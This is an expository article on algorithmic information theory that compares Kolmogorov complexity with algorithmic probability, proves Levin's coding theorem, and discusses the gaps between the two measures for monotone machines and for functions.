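# Shortest-program complexity and algorithmic probability as measures of simplicity

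## What are the two measures?

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics that measures the information in a single object, usually a string of bits, by the computer programs that produce it. It dates from the 1960s and combines Claude Shannon's theory of communication with Alan Turing's theory of computation. Shannon's measure of information applies to a source that emits messages with known probabilities, while the algorithmic theory applies to an individual object without requiring such a source.

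*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) defines two closely related measures of how simple an object is. Shortest-program complexity, better known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. Algorithmic probability is the chance that a computer outputs the object when it runs a program chosen at random. A string of a million ones is simple by both measures, since a very short program prints it and random bits have a fair chance of forming a very short program. Unlike shortest-program complexity, algorithmic probability also counts the longer programs that print the same string.

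### Programs, functions and strings

Much confusion in this subject comes from conflating algorithms, programs and functions. Soares (2022) uses sorting to distinguish them in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. Two algorithms for sorting a list of numbers are quicksort, which splits the list around one of its elements and then sorts each part, and bubblesort, which swaps neighbours until none are in the wrong order. An implementation of quicksort, written as a finite string of bits, is a program, and adding a useless instruction to it gives a different program. All of these compute the same function, which maps each list to its elements in ascending order.

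Given the list 3, 1, 2, each of the programs returns 1, 2, 3, which in binary is one finite string. A program for this single output can print it without sorting anything, while a program for the sorting function has to be right on infinitely many lists.

Every function that a machine can compute has infinitely many programs. For example, Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the function that adds 1 to a number appears infinitely often in any complete list of machines. The two measures treat this redundancy differently.

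### The machine and its programs

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so we must first choose a machine. The usual choice is a universal Turing machine, U. Turing machines are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules, and they can be numbered T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Given a number i and an input, U simulates Tᵢ on that input, so it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. A general-purpose programming language such as LISP or Python would serve equally well.

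The theory also has the essential requirement that U reads its program one bit at a time, from left to right, without going back, and with no blank or end-marker to mark where the program ends. The program is defined as the bits U has read when it halts. If U halts after reading 001, a longer string that starts with 001 cannot also be a program, because U would never reach the extra bits. The halting programs are therefore prefix-free, meaning that none is the beginning of another. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set, but 0, 01, 011 and 111 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

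Give each program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. This is the chance that |p| tosses of a fair coin spell out exactly p. Kraft's inequality states that for any prefix-free set

Σ 2^(−|p|) ≤ 1.

Bédard's proof represents each string by the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that string. For example, 10 stands for the interval from 1/2 up to 3/4. A string of length n covers an interval of length 2^(−n). Two of these intervals overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other, which cannot happen in a prefix-free set. Since the intervals all lie between 0 and 1 and do not overlap, their total length is at most 1. For the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111, the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

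Without the requirement, the second measure would be undefined because its sum would be infinite. For any string x, some machine ignores its input and prints x. If programs could have any form, a description of that machine followed by any bits would be a program for x. There are 2ⁿ ways to add n bits, and each carries a factor of 2^(−n), so every length n would add the same fixed amount to the sum. Bédard recounts that Solomonoff's original sum diverged for this reason.

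### The definitions

For a finite string x, the shortest-program complexity is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

and the algorithmic probability is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all p with U(p) = x.

*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes m(x) as the probability that U prints x and halts when coin flips supply the bits on its input tape. The sum of m(x) over all strings is less than 1 because some random programs run forever and never print a finished string. A probability assignment that sums to less than 1 is called a semimeasure.

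K is a number of bits and m is a probability. The negative log-probability, −log₂ m(x), converts m to bits so that the two can be compared. For example, a probability of 1 in 1,024 becomes 10 bits. Soares proposes replacing K with this quantity, which he calls "alt-complexity".

The definitions carry over to a function f. The input x now sits on a separate tape and adds nothing to the length of the program:

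K(f) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = f(x) for every x },

m(f) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all p with U(p, x) = f(x) for every x.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define K for real-valued functions in the same way, except that the program must compute f(x) to whatever precision the user requests. Kraft's inequality still applies to the sum, because any two programs for f halt on the same input, so neither can be the beginning of the other.

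The negative log-probability can never exceed K on the same machine. The sum that defines m includes the shortest program, whose weight is 2^(−K), and every other term is positive. So m is at least 2^(−K), and taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

−log₂ m ≤ K.

The gap is the difference between K, the length of the object's shortest program, and its negative log-probability. It would be zero if the object had exactly one program, but on a universal machine there are always more, because a programmer can add useless code. To show how the gap grows, Bédard imagines a string with three programs of length K and four that are one bit longer. Together they contribute 3 × 2^(−K) + 4 × 2^(−K−1), or 5 × 2^(−K), to the string's probability, so the negative log-probability is at least log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, below K.

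### Two worked examples

Both examples come from Soares. In the first, a function has exactly two programs, each 17 bits long, so K is 17. Their weights add up to 2 × 2^(−17) = 2^(−16), so the negative log-probability is 16. In general, two programs of equal length have the same total weight as one program that is one bit shorter, and 256 have the same total weight as one that is 8 bits shorter. K is the same whether there are 256 programs of that length or one.

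In the second example, the two measures favor different predictions. Suppose past data have ruled out all but four programs. One is 4 bits long and predicts that the next bit will be 0. The other three are 5 bits long and predict a 1.

| Prediction | Surviving programs | K | Total weight | −log₂ of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one of 4 bits | 4 | 2/32 | 4 |
| 1 | three of 5 bits | 5 | 3/32 | about 3.4 |

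The prediction 0 is simpler by one bit when measured by its shortest program, but 1 is simpler by a little over half a bit when measured by total weight. Someone who trusts only the shortest surviving program will bet on 0, while someone who weighs all four will give 1 a probability of 3/5. The example requires only a group of slightly longer programs that agree with one another.

### How much depends on the machine

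The numbers in these examples depend on the machine as well as the object. Another machine might have a 3-bit program that predicts 1, and then the disagreement would disappear. The invariance theorem keeps the theory from being arbitrary by limiting how much either measure can change from one machine to another.

Suppose V is another machine of the same self-delimiting kind. Because U is universal, there is a fixed header h after which U behaves exactly like V. Put h in front of any program for V and the result is a program for U with the same output, longer by |h| bits. It follows that

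K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |h|.

The same argument applies to the sum m, because each program that contributes to it on V has a counterpart on U with its weight multiplied by 2^(−|h|). So −log₂ m also rises by at most |h| bits from V to U. If V is also universal, a second header gives a bound in the other direction, and each measure then differs between the two machines by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with programming languages, where the header is a compiler written in LISP that translates Java programs.

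The constant can be large. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes a 1965 passage in which Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one machine in a non-arbitrary way. He expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That is small enough to leave the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes, but not the complexity of a function whose shortest program has 17 bits. The paper also points out that in the older version of the theory, without the prefix-free requirement, some universal machines give every string an even complexity and others give every string an odd one. Whether K(x) is 16 or 17 therefore depends on the machine as well as on x. The meaningful theorems are those that still hold when a constant is added, such as statements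 about how K grows as a string gets longer.

Extending this beyond strings requires care. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang considers hypotheses that are probabilistic rules for generating sequences, and gives each one the combined weight of all the codes that describe it. Changing the universal machine can alter that weight by more than a constant factor.

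### Why no algorithm computes either measure

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its K. The proof is by contradiction and adapts the old puzzle about "the smallest number that cannot be described in under twenty words", a phrase that seems to describe that number in under twenty words. Suppose a program for computing K existed. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose K exceeds some large number B. In Bédard's version, this second program consists of a fixed-size part plus about 2 log₂ B bits to write down B. For large enough B, the total is less than B bits, so a program shorter than B bits prints a string whose shortest program is supposedly longer than B bits.

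Bauwens and colleagues note that the proof establishes the stronger result that no computable function stays within a constant of K. This means m is uncomputable too, since by Levin's coding theorem −log₂ m(x) stays within a constant of K(x) for finite strings.

Both can still be approximated, from opposite sides. An algorithm can run every program in parallel, giving each one more and more steps, and record those that halt with output x. The length of the shortest program found so far is an upper bound on K(x), and it can only fall as the search continues. The combined weight of all the programs found so far gives a lower bound on m(x), which can only rise. Because an algorithm can approach m from below, m is called lower semicomputable. Taking the negative logarithm reverses the direction, so −log₂ m is approached from above, as K is. We can't tell how close either approximation is, because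 a program that is still running may yet halt with x, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will halt.

Grünwald and Vitányi mention a weaker but practical method of estimating K by compressing the string with a program such as gzip and taking the length of the result. This estimate can be far too high when the string has a pattern the compressor does not detect. For example, a short program generates the digits of π, but their statistics look random.

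Even the one-sided approach runs into difficulty with functions. We can confirm that a program prints x by running it until it does, but no finite number of trials can confirm that a program sorts every list. Bédard proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program computes even the add-one function. If a particular program comes with a proof that it computes f, its length is an upper limit on K(f), but searching through all programs no longer produces such limits by itself.

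### Where the two ideas came from

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the subject independently and with different aims. Solomonoff, who circulated reports from 1960 and published in 1964, wanted a theory of induction. He began with the probability that a random program produces a given string, an early version of m. Bauwens and colleagues credit his 1964 paper with essentially the invariance result, a year before Kolmogorov's paper. Kolmogorov wanted to define the amount of information in an individual object, and in 1965 he proposed the length of its shortest program. Chaitin was interested in randomness. His first paper, published in 1966, also dealt with program length, but for a specific type of Turing machine. His second gave the general definition, which uses an optimal machine.

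Neither idea was yet in its present form, since programs were not prefix-free and Solomonoff's sum diverged. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, did much to fix these problems. His dissertation of January 1971, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), already has sections on a universal semicomputable measure and on probabilistic machines. He introduced prefix-free complexity in the following years, and Chaitin did so independently soon after. According to Hutter and colleagues, Levin also proved that m is the largest of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, up to a constant factor, and in 1974 he published the coding theorem, which relates Solomonoff's probability to Kolmogorov's shortest program.

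## Why do they agree for single strings?

Levin's coding theorem states that for each universal machine U there is a constant c such that every finite string x satisfies

−log₂ m(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + c.

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program is one of the terms in m(x). The right-hand one limits the gap to c bits, no matter how long or complicated x is, so m(x) is at most 2^c times the weight of the shortest program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) credits Levin with the theorem and also cites independent work by Chaitin, who gave some of the credit to N. Pippenger.

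The right-hand inequality is surprising. It implies that, as Gács (2021) puts it in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, a string with many long descriptions also has a short one. Suppose a string's shortest program has 1,000 bits, and the string has 2^900 programs of that length. Together they contribute 2^(−100) to its probability, so the negative log-probability is at most 100 bits while K is 1,000. Bédard points out that the gap between the two would grow without limit if longer and longer strings had ever more programs of minimal length. The inequality requires the string in this example to have a program of at most 100 + c bits, so the string can exist only if c is at least 900.

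### Counting almost proves it

Probable strings have short programs because there are few of them. The probabilities m(x) sum to less than 1, so fewer than 2^100 strings can have a probability of 2^(−100) or more. An algorithm can list the strings above this level by running all programs and adding a string once the programs found to output it have a combined probability above 2^(−100). A program can then specify any string on the list by its position, which takes at most 100 bits.

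*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses a similar argument and stresses that a string's position on the list is an index of outputs rather than programs. If every string on the list must have twice as many programs of a given length, only half as many strings can qualify, so the index is one bit shorter.

This falls slightly short of the theorem, because the program also has to contain the number 100, to specify which list to make, and to mark where that number ends. Writing a number k in this way adds a small but non-constant overhead of about 2 log₂ k bits, which is 13 bits for 100 and 40 bits for a million.

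Levin's 1971 dissertation had an error term of the same size. He compared the negative logarithm of the largest lower semicomputable distribution with the older version of K, in which programs need not be prefix-free. The negative logarithm exceeded this K by at most about 2 log₂ K bits. Reducing the error term to a constant requires prefix-free programs and a more efficient way of assigning them.

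### The proof

The proof gives every string x a codeword of about −log₂ m(x) bits, such that no codeword is the beginning of another and one fixed machine can decode them all. If m were computable, one could compute a suitable length for each string and then assign codewords using the converse of Kraft's inequality, by which prefix-free codewords with given lengths exist if the weights 2^(−length) sum to at most 1. But an algorithm can only approximate m(x) from below, and it cannot compute how close its estimate is. The proof therefore gives x a new, shorter codeword whenever the estimate has risen enough.

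To estimate m, the algorithm runs all programs in parallel. For each string x, it keeps a running total S(x) of the weights of the programs that have halted with output x. This total rises towards m(x).

**Reserving codewords.** Each time S(x) first reaches a level 2^(−k), where k is a whole number, the algorithm reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. If one program lifts S(x) past several levels at once, only the highest counts. Bédard gives an example in which five programs halt in the following order:

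| Program | Output | Estimate for that output | Codeword reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 01 | 1/16 | 00000 |
| 00110 | 11011 | 1/32 | 000010 |
| 000 | 1 | 1/8 | 0001 |
| 011101 | 11011 | 3/64 | none |
| 111 | 11011 | 11/64 | 0010 |

The fourth program raises the estimate for 11011 from 2/64 to 3/64, still below the next level, 1/16. The fifth adds 1/8 and takes the estimate past both 1/16 and 1/8, so 11011 gets a 4-bit codeword in addition to its old 6-bit one.

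Let 2^(−k) be the highest level that S(x) reaches. The last codeword reserved for x has k + 1 bits, so it has weight 2^(−k−1). The earlier ones are longer and all differ in length, so their weights are at most 2^(−k−2), 2^(−k−3) and so on. The total weight of the codewords for x is therefore less than 2^(−k), which is at most m(x). Summed over all strings, the total weight is less than the sum of m(x), which is less than 1.

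The algorithm must assign each codeword before later requests arrive, so it can't sort the lengths and assign the shortest codewords first, as the usual proof of the converse of Kraft's inequality does. It can still succeed by treating codewords as intervals between 0 and 1, as in the proof of Kraft's inequality. At first the whole interval is free. When a request for a codeword of L bits arrives, the algorithm takes the smallest free interval of length at least 2^(−L). If that interval is too long, the algorithm halves it, leaves the right half free, and repeats with the left half until it has a piece of length 2^(−L).

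No two free intervals have the same length. The cuts leave one piece of each length from half the original interval's length down to the codeword's, and no interval of those lengths was free before, or the algorithm would have chosen it. Suppose that every free interval is shorter than the 2^(−L) needed for a request. Their lengths are different powers of 1/2, so they add up to less than 2^(−L). Granting the request would then push the total weight of all the reservations above 1, but that total is always less than 1. So the algorithm never runs out of room. This stronger form of Kraft's inequality is called the Kraft–Chaitin inequality, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) presents it as the main reason for the success of prefix-free complexity.

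**Decoding.** S(x) never reaches the level above 2^(−k), so m(x) is at most 2^(−k+1), and k is at most −log₂ m(x) + 1. The last codeword for x therefore has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. A decoder T can recover x from it by repeating the procedure until it assigns that codeword to a string. T also has to find the end of the codeword without an end-marker. In Bédard's solution, T reads another bit only if the bits read so far begin a longer codeword that it has found. When they match a codeword exactly, T prints the corresponding string and halts.

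Since U is universal, it can simulate T after reading a fixed header h. The header followed by the codeword is a program for x, and so

K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + 2 + |h|.

This proves the theorem with c = |h| + 2. Gács assigns codewords by a simpler rule, cutting one interval after another from the left. His intervals do not always line up with binary strings, so his codeword lengths can exceed −log₂ m(x) by up to 4 bits instead of 2.

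### Why the programs have to halt

The proof depends on the fact that a halted program can't change its output. Once the program 111 has printed 11011 and halted, its weight of 1/8 counts permanently toward that string's probability. The algorithm can therefore reserve a codeword immediately and never has to revoke it.

Reserving codewords for outputs would fail if programs could replace their output later. A one-bit program has a weight of 1/2, which is enough to reserve a two-bit codeword for whatever it prints. If it changed its output four times, it would need five two-bit codewords, but only four exist. The algorithm couldn't cancel the earlier reservations, because the decoder might already have used them. The same step fails for functions, because no finite run can confirm that a program computes the right function.

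### How many programs can a string have?

The theorem also limits redundancy. Each n-bit program for x adds 2^(−n) to m(x), and m(x) is at most 2^(c−K(x)). If x has N programs of n bits, then

N ≤ 2^(n − K(x) + c).

Equivalently, a string with 2^r programs of n bits has a program of at most n − r + c bits.

Suppose, for example, that c is 20 and the shortest program for x has 300 bits. Then x has at most 2^20 programs of 300 bits, or about a million, and at most 2^120 programs of 400 bits. The latter make up at most one in 2^280 of all 400-bit strings. A string with 2^250 programs of 400 bits would also have a program of 170 bits or fewer.

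Setting n equal to K(x) shows that no string has more than 2^c shortest programs, so the growth that Bédard considered cannot occur. Gács estimates the count N more exactly, at about 2^(n−K(x,n)), where K(x,n) is the length of the shortest program that prints both x and the number n. To get the upper bound, he modifies the machine so that it prints the length of its program along with the output. Random bits then produce the pair (x,n) with probability N × 2^(−n). Since m is the largest lower semicomputable semimeasure up to a constant factor, this probability is at most a constant times m(x,n). The lower bound depends on how he builds his universal machine, because on other machines a string may have no programs of certain lengths.

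K(x,n) must exceed K(x) by a growing amount for most n. Otherwise, if x had 2^(n−K(x)) programs of every length n, each length would add the same amount to m(x), and the sum would diverge, as Solomonoff's original sum did.

Gács's count also contradicts one of Ruffini's conclusions. He claims that if a random program has printed x, the probability that it is k bits longer than the shortest one falls at least as fast as 2^(−k), up to a constant factor. That is true of any single program of that length, but there may be almost 2^k times as many programs of that length as shortest programs. When the two bounds he combines are multiplied, the powers of 2 cancel and leave only a constant. On Gács's machine, the combined share of these longer programs falls no faster than about 1/(k (log₂ k)²), because k itself can be written in roughly log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k bits. Long programs can therefore account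 for a substantial share of a string's probability. The theorem guarantees only that the shortest program accounts for at least a fraction 2^(−c) of the total.

### How large is the constant?

In this proof, c consists of 2 bits for rounding and a much larger header that describes the decoder to U. Leuenberger (2024), in the mailing-list discussion *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem*, asked whether anyone had estimated it. He noted that the standard textbook proof ends with a constant of 4 bits, but for a "somewhat contrived" machine built for the proof. On a simpler machine the constant would be much larger.

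A contrived machine can make the gap small for every string. Let U′ be a machine that first reads one bit and then behaves like U if the bit is 1, or like the decoder T if it is 0. U′ is universal because U is. Adding a 0 to the front of the last codeword for x gives a program for x on U′ of at most −log₂ m(x) + 3 bits, where m still refers to U. The probability of x on U′ is the average of its probabilities on U and T. The probability on T is the total weight of the codewords for x, which is at most m(x), so the average is also at most m(x). The negative log-probability on U′ is therefore at least −log₂ m(x), which leaves a gap of at most 3 bits. So whether c is large depends on the machine.

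For a language that someone might program in, one has to write the decoder and count its bits. Chaitin did this for simpler theorems in his course *The Limits of Mathematics*. Every program for his universal machine begins with a LISP expression describing the machine to simulate, at eight bits per character. In a 1994 version of the course, which uses seven bits per character, he shows that K(x) is at most 2|x| + 140, where |x| is the length of x. The 140 bits are a 20-character LISP expression. The complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus 56 bits. In another version from the same year, with a slightly different LISP, the two constants are 469 and 140, respectively.

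John Tromp, who replied to Leuenberger, knew of no program for the coding theorem. For comparison, he gave a simpler result that bounds the complexity of a pair (x, y) by K(x) plus the complexity of y given the shortest program for x. Its constant is 2,872 bits in Chaitin's LISP, and Tromp expected a program for the coding theorem to be far larger. In Tromp's own language, binary lambda calculus, the constant for the simpler result is 784 bits. Lambda calculus is a minimal notation in which everything is a function. According to *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT*, Tromp devised the binary version to study such constants, after Chaitin had dismissed lambda calculus as too slow to use.

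Leuenberger later reported finding a more direct proof of the coding theorem, with a constant about equal to the one for Tromp's simpler result. He posted neither the proof nor a program, so his figure is unverified.

If c were 784 bits, for example, the uncertainty would be less than 0.1 percent of K for a patternless string of a million bits, whose K is about a million. For a string of 20 bits, the permitted gap would be many times the string's length, so we couldn't use the theorem to determine whether the two measures rank two such strings in the same order. This matters for work such as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), which uses the theorem to estimate K from how often strings appear as outputs.

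Even for long strings, the agreement looks much weaker when measured in probability than in bits. A gap of 784 bits means that m(x) is about 10^236 times the weight of the shortest program. In Soares's example of one 4-bit program against three 5-bit programs, a difference of less than 2 bits was enough to make the two measures favor different predictions. The coding theorem is far too imprecise to rule out differences that small.

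### When another string is given

The theorem also holds when the machine already has another string y. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when y is on a separate tape, and m(x|y) is the combined weight of all programs that do this. The same proof works with y on the tape, and the same constant holds for every x and y. *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity and universal probability* (Vitányi, 2013) gives this proof in full because several publications had referred to the result without a complete proof.

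Vitányi also showed that the result fails if one uses the textbook definition of conditional probability. This takes the probability of the pair x and y and divides it by the total probability of all pairs whose second member is y:

m(x,y) / Σ m(z,y), summed over all z.

For every length n, there are strings x and y, with y of length n, for which the negative logarithm of this ratio differs from K(x|y) by an amount of order log n, so no constant bounds the difference for all strings.

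The discrepancy arises because the negative logarithm of the ratio is K(x,y) − K(y), up to a constant. By a standard identity, that is the length of the shortest program for x when the machine is given both y and K(y). K is uncomputable, so the machine cannot in general work out K(y) from y, and for some strings being given K(y) shortens the program by about log n bits. When m(x|y) is defined directly from programs that read y, the machine is given only y.

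## Do they agree for sequences without an end?

The coding theorem applies to programs that print a finite string and halt. A program that prints the digits of π never halts, and at any moment it has printed only the beginning of its output. We can extend both measures to such programs by asking how simple it is to produce an output that begins with a given string x.

### Monotone machines

A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output bit by bit, from left to right, and never erases what it has written. It may run forever. Reading more input can only lengthen the output, so if the input p makes the output begin with x, so does every input that starts with p.

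Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines the two measures on a universal monotone machine U:

Km(x) = min { |p| : U(p) begins with x },

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all minimal p for which U(p) begins with x,

KM(x) = −log₂ M(x).

A program p is minimal here if no shorter beginning of p makes the output begin with x. Without this restriction, the sum would count p, p0 and p1 separately, although every input that begins with p0 or p1 also begins with p. M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when coin flips supply the input, and M is known as Solomonoff's distribution. Notation varies, and *Relations Between Varieties of Kolmogorov Complexities* (Uspensky and Shen, 1996) uses KM for the length of the shortest program and KA for the negative log-probability.

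KM(x) is at most Km(x), because the shortest program contributes one of the terms in M(x). Both can be much smaller than K(x). A short program that prints zeros forever works for a string of n zeros for any n, so Km and KM stay below a fixed constant. For K, the program must also specify where to stop, which takes about 20 bits or more for most values of n around a million.

### Levin's conjecture

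Levin, who introduced Km in 1973, conjectured that Km(x) and KM(x) differ by at most a constant, as K and −log₂ m do. He proved only a logarithmic bound in general, but a constant bound for an important class of sequences.

Suppose a computable probability distribution μ generates the sequence, so that an algorithm can calculate the probability μ(x) that it begins with x to any precision. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into two parts of lengths μ(0) and μ(1), divide the first part into lengths μ(00) and μ(01), and so on. Each string x then has an interval of length μ(x), which contains the intervals of all its extensions. A codeword for x is a binary interval that fits inside this one, and it needs only a few bits more than −log₂ μ(x). A monotone machine can decode it by printing each further bit of output once the input has settled which half it is in. Therefore

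Km(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ) + c,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. With probability 1, a sequence generated by μ also has the property that M(x) never exceeds μ(x) by more than some constant factor, for any of its beginnings x. It follows that Km and KM stay within a constant of each other along the whole sequence, although the constant depends on the sequence.

This method fails for M itself. Like m, M can only be approximated from below, so an algorithm has to assign intervals without knowing how long they will need to be.

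Gács (1983), in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability*, showed that the conjecture is false. For every constant c, there are infinitely many strings x with Km(x) − KM(x) greater than c.

### Why the constant is lost

In the proof of the coding theorem, a new codeword can go anywhere there is room, and there is always room because the probabilities m(x) sum to less than 1.

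The probabilities M(x) have no such limit, and their sum over all strings is infinite. A machine that copies its input to its output already gives every string of length n the probability 2^(−n), so each length contributes at least a fixed amount to the sum. This means there isn't enough room to give every string codewords of its own. Codewords must keep their order as the output grows. For example, the codewords for 00 and 01 have to lie within the space that belongs to 0, and an input that has produced 01 can't later be used for 00.

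The problem disappears for strings that don't extend one another. Uspensky and Shen double every bit of x and add 01 at the end, so that 10 becomes 110001. No string of this form is the beginning of another, and for these strings Km, KM and K agree up to a constant.

The proof in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* turns the conflict into a game about computer memory. One player, User, requests space for various strings and may increase these requests later. The other player, Server, allocates the space permanently. A request for a string also counts as a request for each of its beginnings. Server must give each string some of its space in one piece, because a large unbroken piece of memory has a short address.

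A small version shows why Server has difficulty. The memory has 16 cells, grouped into 8 pairs. Each cell stands for a four-bit codeword, and each pair for the three bits that its two codewords share. A string with a request of 1/16 needs one cell, and a string with a request of 1/8 needs a whole pair.

User picks nine strings, none of which is the beginning of another, and requests 1/16 for one extension of each, such as x0 for a string x. Server has only eight pairs, so it can't keep one for each string. If it leaves f pairs empty, at most 8 − f strings can have a pair to themselves, so at least f + 1 strings have no room to expand. User then requests another 1/16 for the other extension, x1, of f + 1 of these strings. Each now has a total request of 1/8 and needs an empty pair, but there are only f, so Server loses.

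Nine cells occupy at least five pairs, so f is at most 3 and the requests total at most 9/16 + 4/16 = 13/16 of the memory. Server therefore had enough space in total, but couldn't tell which strings would need more. Keeping a neighbouring cell free wastes that cell if the request never grows, while using it for something else wastes the original cell if the request does grow.

With twice as much memory, Server could give each string its own pair and win this small game. Allowing a constant c in Levin's conjecture gives Server 2^c times as much memory. To defeat every constant, User nests such games, requesting memory for extensions of extensions before increasing the request for the original string. Each extra level of nesting increases the proportion of memory that Server wastes.

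To apply this to complexity, we treat the universal machine as Server. It allocates space by producing outputs from inputs, and an algorithm can track these allocations and play User's winning strategy against it. User's requests form a semimeasure that an algorithm can approximate from below, and M is at least as large as any such semimeasure up to a constant factor. So a string x with a large request has a large M(x). When Server fails to give x a large enough piece, x has no correspondingly short program.

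### How large can the gap be?

The answer depends on whether the sequences consist of bits or of arbitrary whole numbers, and secondary sources have confused the two cases. *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity* (Hutter, 2003) assumes binary sequences but gives a logarithmic lower bound on the gap between the two measures. Hutter's 2005 paper states only that the gap is unbounded, but that it can grow logarithmically for an infinite alphabet, such as the whole numbers.

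The difference comes from Gács's proof, whose main result is about sequences of whole numbers. For these, the gap reaches about log₂ n at infinitely many lengths n. It can't be much larger, because a program can first specify n in K(n) bits and then use the coding theorem for sequences of length n. This gives Km(x) ≤ KM(x) + K(n) + c, and Gács showed that this bound is essentially the best possible in terms of length.

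With whole numbers, User has unlimited extensions to choose from at every step, but a binary string has only two one-bit extensions. User therefore has to write each number in bits, and the numbers needed for the nested games are enormous. Uspensky and Shen quote Gács's remark that for binary strings his proof gives only the inverse of a version of Ackermann's function. Ackermann's function grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, so its inverse tends to infinity very slowly. Standard versions of the inverse are below 5 for any string that could be stored in practice.

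Day's *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (2009, journal version 2011) raised the binary lower bound to the order of log log n. Its strategy plays against many strings in parallel instead of one after another, which greatly reduces the number of nested games. To make Server waste a factor of d, the strategy needs binary strings of length n, where n is about d^(Cd) for some constant C. Then log n is about Cd log d, and taking logarithms again makes log d about log log n. A factor of d in probability is a gap of log₂ d bits, which gives the bound.

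For binary strings, the known bounds therefore put the largest gap at length n between the order of log log n and the order of log n. At a million bits, log₂ log₂ n is about 4 and log₂ n is about 20. These figures show only how fast the bounds grow, since both bounds involve unspecified constants.

### The logarithmic upper bound

A second upper bound depends on the probability of x instead of its length:

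Km(x) ≤ KM(x) + K(k) + c,

where k is KM(x) rounded up to a whole number. Some authors write the middle term as Km(KM(x)), treating the number as a single complete symbol, for which Km and K are the same up to a constant.

Suppose we know k and want a program for a string x whose probability M(x) is greater than 2^(−k). An algorithm can approximate M from below and list every string whose probability exceeds 2^(−k). The list may be infinite, but its strings form a tree with few branches. If no string in a group is the beginning of another, any given output can begin with at most one of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Since each probability is greater than 2^(−k), the group has fewer than 2^k strings.

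When a new string extends the current end of a branch, the algorithm lengthens that branch, and when the string departs from all existing branches, it starts a new one. Every string on the list therefore lies on one of the branches. The current ends of the branches are never beginnings of one another, so there are always fewer than 2^k branches, and k bits are enough to name one. A monotone machine can read k and the number of a branch, then print the branch as it grows without erasing anything.

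The program needs K(k) bits for k and k bits for the branch. Rounding adds at most a constant. Since K(k) is at most about log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k, a string with a KM of 1,000 bits has a Km of at most about 1,017 bits plus the constant.

The argument holds for single strings but not for sets of strings. Let G be the set of all n-bit strings with Km of at least n − 1. There are fewer than 2^(n−1) programs shorter than n − 1 bits, so G contains more than half of all n-bit strings. A random output therefore begins with a member of G with probability at least some constant that does not depend on n, but every program that produces such an output has at least n − 1 bits. For the set G, the two measures therefore differ by about n bits.

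*The EL Theorem* (2019) limits the gap for finite sets like this one, in which no string is the beginning of another. Up to logarithmic terms, the gap is at most the amount of information the set contains about the halting problem, that is, about which programs halt. G must contain almost n bits of this information. A set that an algorithm could easily produce contains very little, so its gap is small.

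### The whole of a computable sequence

The upper bound for single strings also limits the gap for an infinite sequence ω, if some program prints ω. This also covers functions, whose values can be listed in order as a sequence. Let Km(ω) be the length of the shortest program that prints all of ω, and let M(ω) be the probability that random input produces it. Hutter notes that the gap along a computable sequence is finite but doesn't specify its size. The following derivation shows that it is at most logarithmic.

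As we take longer and longer beginnings x of ω, M(x) falls towards M(ω), so KM(x) rises towards −log₂ M(ω). This limit is finite, because the program that prints ω contributes a positive amount to M(ω). Rounded up to a whole number, KM(x) can change only finitely often and must eventually settle at some value k. From then on, each beginning of ω has a program of at most

L = k + K(k) + c

bits. These could be different programs for different beginnings. But there are only finitely many programs of at most L bits and infinitely many beginnings, so at least one of the programs must work for infinitely many of them. Its output agrees with ω to any length we choose, and so it prints all of ω. Hence

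Km(ω) ≤ k + K(k) + c.

Since k is less than −log₂ M(ω) + 1, the gap is at most K(k) + c + 1 bits, which is logarithmic in k. The derivation proves that the short program exists but does not identify it.

Gács's and Day's lower bounds apply to finite beginnings, so they don't show that a whole sequence can have a large gap. A string x can have a large M(x) even if every endless sequence that starts with x is improbable, because the probability may be spread over many different continuations.

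## Do they agree for functions?

Soares defines both measures for functions, and his main example is sorting. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang reports that many readers responded that, by the coding theorem, the two measures differ by at most a constant. Lang thinks they were wrong, because the theorem is about finite strings and its proof does not work for functions.

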